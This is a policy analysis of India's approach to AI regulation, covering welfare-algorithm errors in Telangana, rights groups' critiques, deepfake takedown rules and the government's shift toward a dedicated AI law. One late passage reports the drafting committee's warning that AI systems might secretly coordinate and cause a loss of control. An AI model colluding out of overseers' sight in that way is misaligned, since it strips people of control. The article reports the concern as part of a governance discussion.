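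Predictive policing raises a related problem. Delhi's crime-mapping software uses police records and calls to police hotlines to predict where crime will occur. An ethnographic study from 2017 to 2019, which the two organisations cite, found that these inputs reflected biases of caste, religion, gender and class. If police have watched a poor neighbourhood more closely, they have recorded more crime there. The software then sends them back, and they record still more. The committee's proposed bias audits could detect this loop, but no police force would have to commission one.

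Since July 2025 the central government has also required facial recognition for take-home food rations for pregnant women, new mothers, young children and adolescent girls. Registration involves a code sent to the phone number linked to the woman's Aadhaar identity, but that number may be out of date or belong to a male relative. Childcare workers who distribute the rations report poor connections and failed scans in bad light. In *Automating Exclusion*, Kishwar and Goyal (2026) call for offline access, published refusal rates and statutory remedies before the government fully enforces such requirements.

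The committee relies on the DPDP Act to protect personal data through its rules on consent, limited purposes and minimal collection. But the Act has broad exemptions for the state. Section 17, for instance, lets the central government exempt state agencies on grounds such as security and public order. A government agency may therefore be free of rules that bind a bank doing similar things with the same data. IFF and its co-author want limits on purpose, quantity and storage to apply to the state's processing too.

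The Act also makes government systems harder to examine. It amended the Right to Information Act to bar disclosure of "personal information" in general, and critics fear that officials will cite this to refuse questions about how a system works. Private contractors can be another obstacle, and IFF gives the example of Digi Yatra, an airport facial recognition project that is run by a private non-profit and falls outside the information law.

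### Samagra Vedika

Telangana's Samagra Vedika platform combines government databases to build a profile of each resident. Police used it first, to identify criminals, and the state government later used it to check who qualified for welfare. Its best-known errors happened years before the guidelines, but they offer a way to test what the committee's advice would change.

One of the people it failed was Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad. The authorities denied her subsidised food because the system confused her late husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. The investigation that uncovered her case, published by Al Jazeera, found that Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Many of these decisions may have been correct. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is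 declared rich, a living man dead* puts the number of people wrongly denied food at over 15,000.

Before launch, the fairness sutra would have encouraged Telangana to test how well the system matched names, and a risk classification might have marked welfare decisions as high-risk. But the state would not have had to run the tests or publish the results. Outsiders could not easily have tested the system themselves. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty, described investigating such systems as "extremely challenging" without regulation or transparency (Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024)).

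Human oversight could have made the biggest difference when the system produced the false match. The committee wants people to be able to review or override outputs "before they cause harm". Here, that could have meant a home visit before anyone stopped the food. But officials were already involved and believed the system over Bee. When they later accepted that it was wrong, they gave another reason for refusing her. Oversight helps only if the official has to check the facts independently and has a reason to doubt the machine.

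Officials also gave Bee no notice. The sutra on understandable systems calls for explanations of what a system means for the user. If officials had followed it, they could have told Bee about the car, and she could have answered that it belonged to someone else. But the committee does not give people a right to a warning or a hearing before they lose a benefit.

A grievance channel in her own language would have given Bee somewhere to complain. But the department that had denied her food could have run that channel, and the guidelines would not have required it to restore her rations while it considered her complaint. She would still have had to prove that she did not own a car.

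Existing law did eventually help some families, as the committee would expect. After Telangana's High Court declined to hear the activist SQ Masood's challenge to the cancellations, the Supreme Court ordered officials to verify all the cancelled cards in the field and said the state should have been more cautious (The News Minute's *Should be cautious SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards*). But going to court is slow, and Bee had waited more than seven years for her rations, according to the Reporters' Collective.

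An incident database might have exposed the pattern sooner, because families could have reported wrongful cancellations to it, but it would not have given anyone the power to suspend the system. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* reports that the state went on to use Samagra Vedika for new applications. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, uses Bee's case to argue that almost all of India's AI rules target platforms and private companies, and that the state needs to meet the same standard.

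### Why rights groups opposed binding rules on synthetic content

On 10 February 2026 the IT ministry issued binding rules on realistic audio, images and video generated or altered by computer. The rules took effect ten days later. Platforms must label this synthetic content and, where technically feasible, embed permanent data about its origin. They must also use technical measures to stop users from making unlawful material, such as non-consensual sexual images. If a court or the government orders them to remove unlawful synthetic content, they have three hours to comply, down from 36.

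IFF opposed these rules even though it had spent a year asking for binding duties. In a statement that NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026) reproduced in full, it said that AI does need regulation but that the government was expanding its powers of censorship. It made three main objections:

- Three hours leave no time for meaningful human review, so platforms will remove lawful content to be safe.
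- The ban on false portrayals "likely to deceive" could cover satire and political commentary.
- Platforms may have to reveal a user's identity to a complainant without a court order, which could expose dissenters to harassment.

These objections are consistent with IFF's other demands. It wants the developers and users of powerful systems, including the state, to have duties that the people affected can enforce. The February rules instead make platforms police what users publish, often on the government's orders. IFF says that in many cases the person whose content is removed never receives the order or a hearing, much as Telangana cancelled food cards without notice. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, objected to the focus on platforms. "We cannot regulate AI by only regulating intermediaries," said its director, Sam Gregory, who wanted accountability at every stage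 of an AI system's development and use.

Labels could also make sources harder to protect, because a whistleblower who uses AI to redact a document could leave a permanent digital trace, as Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India's AI governance* (2026) explains. The drafting committee had itself warned that tracing tools could threaten privacy and that malicious users could get around them.

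The case for fast takedowns is strongest for victims of sexual deepfakes, since a fake image can spread widely in a day. In their report, IFF and its co-author document non-consensual sexual images made with X's chatbot Grok and AI-generated videos that demonise Muslims, and they call for audits and disclosure of how well AI companies' safeguards work. Satire and news need more time for review than intimate images do, but the February rules set the same three-hour deadline for any synthetic content that an order declares unlawful.

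## How has Ravindran defended the approach, and has the case against a new law held?

The IT ministry made its February rules on synthetic content under the IT Act of 2000, without needing a new statute. This fits the committee's main claim that India can deal with many AI risks through existing laws. By July, however, the ministry's top civil servant was saying that India might need a separate AI law.

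### The committee's argument

In MeitY's guidelines, the committee says the main goal for now is to use AI for economic growth, inclusion and global competitiveness. It wants a framework that encourages adoption but lets regulators step in as risks emerge. Its case for doing this without an AI law has five steps:

1. *Regulate uses.* Sectoral regulators should govern what people do with AI, and the government should leave the underlying technology alone.
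2. *Apply existing laws.* Laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime cover many of the risks, provided that regulators enforce them promptly and consistently.
3. *Collect evidence.* A national incident database should show what harm AI causes in India, and how.
4. *Amend where there are gaps.* The government should update particular laws that do not fit AI, and add rights or obligations if existing rules cannot handle a new risk.
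5. *Draft new laws later.* These would respond to "emerging risks and capabilities".

Regulating uses makes sense when the danger depends on the setting. A language model needs little scrutiny when a bank uses it to summarise meetings, but a lot when the bank uses it to refuse loans. Abhishek Singh, the committee member who heads the IndiaAI Mission, described the policy similarly a month before the guidelines were published. He said that to encourage innovation, India had chosen to regulate only the harm caused by AI, and that the Reserve Bank would be the main regulator of AI in finance, according to The Week's *To encourage innovation we chose to regulate only harm caused by AI* (2025).

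### Testing the committee's examples

Deepfakes are the committee's best example, as the February rules showed, and personal data is a weaker one. The committee relies on the DPDP Act to govern AI training, but it also lists basic questions that the Act leaves open. These include how far developers can rely on the exemptions for publicly available data and for research, and whether the rule that companies may use data only for a stated purpose is compatible with how AI systems work. The Act could therefore apply to a developer's industry without restricting the developer from training a model on public profiles.

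The law against prenatal sex selection shows why the committee prefers amendments. A general AI law would probably add little here, because the misuse of AI on scans is specific to one medical practice that a dedicated statute already covers.

The IT Act is a harder case because it sorts companies into categories such as "intermediary" and "publisher", and it is unclear which fits a company that develops an AI model. If the developer lacks an intermediary's immunity, as the committee suspects, it still does not know what it must do to avoid liability. The committee therefore wants to amend the act to clarify how the law classifies AI systems, what obligations apply and who is liable. An amendment that did all this would be close to an AI law in substance, and Parliament would have to pass it in the same way.

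The committee's proposals for closing gaps in the law would remove some restrictions on AI companies to help innovation, as well as add protections. Indian copyright law, for example, has only limited exceptions for private use and research, which may not cover commercial AI training. The committee favours an exception for text and data mining, with protections for copyright holders, and left the details to a separate government committee.

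### What Ravindran has said himself

Ravindran's public remarks are less detailed than the committee's text. He spoke about the need for AI regulation well before the government asked him to work on it. Nair's *How could AI be regulated without hobbling innovation?* (2023), a March interview with him for the news site Scroll, covers the ethical use of AI and how to regulate it. It also covers facial recognition, which later became one of the rights groups' main concerns about the guidelines.

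In a talk in Chennai in January 2025, while the subcommittee's draft was open for public comment, Ravindran called for a holistic approach to AI regulation, as Abhishek and Karthikeya reported in *Holistic approach needed for AI regulation* (2025).

He was more specific on 7 October 2025, at a conclave on AI governance that his centre organised. According to IIT Madras (2025), he said that AI technologies are so varied that governing them requires a "multi-pronged approach" that includes voluntary commitments from service providers and active participation by users and other stakeholders. He did not say whether any part of the approach should be legally binding. At the same event, his centre published a discussion paper proposing a national database of AI incidents that would draw on smaller ones. The guidelines set out a similar design a month later.

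On 20 February 2026 Ravindran spoke about the lack of evidence on AI's social effects in India. "All of these stories are coming to us from the west," he said, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). He wanted research on how AI affects Indian children and society. His argument supports the committee's plan to collect local evidence before writing new rules, but a lack of Indian data does not show that AI is doing little harm in India.

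Ravindran gave his fullest defence in June 2026 in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, a podcast interview with Nidhi Singh of the think tank Carnegie India (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). According to the AI-generated transcript, he said the guidelines are as much about helping people use AI as about regulating it. When Singh described them as techno-legal, he replied that this was only one part of them. The technology "is not there yet", he said, so India also has to consider self-regulation, voluntary commitments and incident reporting.

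The committee gives a different reason for voluntary measures, saying that heavy rules could burden a young industry. Ravindran's reason explains why India cannot yet rely on software to enforce the law, but not why companies' commitments should be voluntary in the meantime. A regulator does not need a techno-legal system to require companies to report serious failures, and the telecom regulator, TRAI, has since proposed such a requirement.

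Ravindran also defended cooperation with AI companies, saying they are "not the big bad wolf in the picture". His main example was a set of voluntary commitments from the February summit in New Delhi, in which AI companies agreed to consider the needs of the Global South and to publish data on how people use their systems. Ravindran called this a major step because governments need such data before they can make policy on problems such as job losses. But he acknowledged that the organisers had kept the commitments "lightweight" and that two companies had still declined to sign. The commitments may produce useful data, but they are weak evidence that companies will volunteer for costly safeguards.

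### Risks from the most capable models

In the same interview, Nidhi Singh asked whether the risks of frontier AI (the most capable models) were growing faster than the frameworks for managing them. She mentioned models that can find software vulnerabilities and exploit them in several steps without human help. Ravindran compared such developments to "black swan events", which people fail to anticipate however carefully they plan. He considered these models alarming if India was complacent, but beneficial if defenders used the same tools to fix their software first. He expected automated vulnerability checks to become routine in software testing.

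He was less confident about India's access to these tools, because companies in two countries control the most capable models. He thought India should try to join those two countries, and could use access to its large market as leverage. He said governments would have to settle the matter between themselves, and admitted to being "a little lost" in international politics.

These models expose a weakness in regulating only how AI is used. A model that can break into computer systems threatens banks, hospitals and telecom networks at once, and an attacker can use it against them even if none of them has adopted AI. Each sectoral regulator can tell its own firms to improve their security, but none oversees the company that built the model.

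The committee partly foresaw this problem. It warned that AI systems might secretly coordinate and cause a "disruptive loss of control". It also wrote that autonomous AI agents "may require us to rethink our current approaches to governance". It proposed monitoring standards, audit trails and human checks at critical points, but did not propose letting the AI Safety Institute demand access to a model before release.

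Ravindran did not propose new legislation in response to these risks, and Nidhi Singh did not ask him about an Indian AI law. He does not appear to have replied publicly to critics such as Amber Sinha or the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), or commented on the law that officials began discussing two weeks later.

Ravindran may be more favourable to regulation at the international level. He is the only Indian on the United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI, and on 22 June 2026 *The Indian Express* published an article featuring him on why regulation matters. Ease My Prep's *An expert member of the world's first global scientific body on AI* (2026) summarises the article for civil service candidates. It says that globally agreed minimum regulations would protect countries that lack the capacity to write strong rules and could otherwise become "digital colonies". The wording is the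 study site's, so it is uncertain how closely it follows Ravindran's own position. In the podcast, he had opposed prescriptive global policy because countries' needs differ, though a country could accept a few common minimum rules and still decide the rest for itself.

### Arguments for and against a separate law

The government's main argument against an AI law was that it could be premature or "half-baked", because the technology changes quickly and is hard to define. Law School Policy Review (2026) sets out this argument, compares India with the UK and Singapore, and calls for enforceable safeguards.

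If Parliament wrote today's technical categories into a premature law, it might soon have to change them. It can reduce that risk by putting general duties in an act and letting regulators update the details. The IT Act already works this way, which is how the ministry could regulate deepfakes under a law from 2000. The drawback is that a broadly worded act gives officials a lot of power, which IFF feared when the ministry issued its February rules.

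The UK and Singapore are not strong precedents for a single AI statute either. In 2023 the UK government also chose to rely on existing regulators, and Singapore's model governance framework is voluntary. Sectoral regulators could instead set enforceable safeguards, as TRAI's draft shows. This would be quicker than passing a new law, but it would miss systems that no sectoral regulator supervises, such as recruitment tools and police software.

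Pattanaik wants a dedicated law and thinks its content matters more than whether it passes. He recommends borrowing the risk-based design of the EU's AI Act, while learning from Europe's mistakes and building on India's digital public infrastructure. He wants the law to bind both the state and business. Since the EU's risk categories depend largely on how people use a system, India could adopt this model and still regulate uses of AI, as the committee recommends.

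A separate law would have three main advantages over amendments. It could cover products that fall between sectors, impose duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and set one standard for companies and government agencies. Amendments to the IT Act might achieve the first two, but the third would also require changing the DPDP Act's exemptions for the state.

The strongest argument against a new law is that India struggles to enforce the laws it has. The committee itself mentions "constraints on regulatory capacity", and a new act would not solve this unless it came with money and trained staff. A new act would also have limited power over models from abroad. India could set conditions for companies that offer AI services in the country, but it could do much less about a model that anyone can download. Ravindran similarly said in June that freely available models would make it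 difficult to control the side effects of frontier AI.

### The government's change of position

S. Krishnan, the IT secretary, gave the first clear sign of a change. In his foreword to the guidelines, he had praised their "agile and flexible policy architecture". At a cybersecurity event on 3 July 2026, eight months after the guidelines came out, he said that existing laws had been adequate for the government's initial concerns about AI, such as deepfakes and labour issues, but that new threats might require a new law. He said that he and the minister had always said they would consider regulation when the time was right, and that "it appears that the time is getting right" (quoted in Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). He gave no timetable.

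Later that month Krishnan said that the United States, which had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to certain frontier models. He wanted a "well-calibrated set of rules", with safeguards that AI platforms "must follow" but that would not stifle innovation, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). This was a clear move away from voluntary measures, though he did not say which companies or models the rules would cover.

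IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw went further in October. On the 8th he promised a consultation paper within a month. On the 23rd he said that the risks of AI now required legislation and that the paper would come out in the next few weeks, according to the Malayalam-language newspaper Madhyamam (2026).

Hindustan Times reported on 6 December that the ministry had missed the deadline and attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. The fast pace of change had earlier made the government wary of a premature law, but the government now gave it as the reason for both wanting a law and the delay.

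### Did the committee get it wrong?

A new law would be consistent with the guidelines. The committee judged a law unnecessary only "at this stage", and its action plan includes new laws for emerging risks. Krishnan's account also supports the committee's view that existing laws could handle the first problems. Critics who wanted a law from the start can reply that the government lost time, since even a bill introduced in 2027 would take a while to pass and enforce.

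But the government has not followed the order of the committee's plan, which was to collect evidence of harm in India, review the gaps and amend existing laws before drafting new ones. Krishnan instead based his case on new threats and on what other countries were doing. This may be sensible, because a database of past incidents is a poor guide to new kinds of danger. It suggests the committee relied too heavily on evidence of past harm, at least for the most capable models.

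The government has also not accepted most of the critics' arguments. Krishnan and Vaishnaw spoke of growing risks and safeguards for AI platforms, whereas rights groups had focused on discrimination, redress and the state's own use of AI. A law limited to frontier models and cybersecurity would not add protection for people who lose welfare benefits because of a faulty algorithm, as happened in Telangana.
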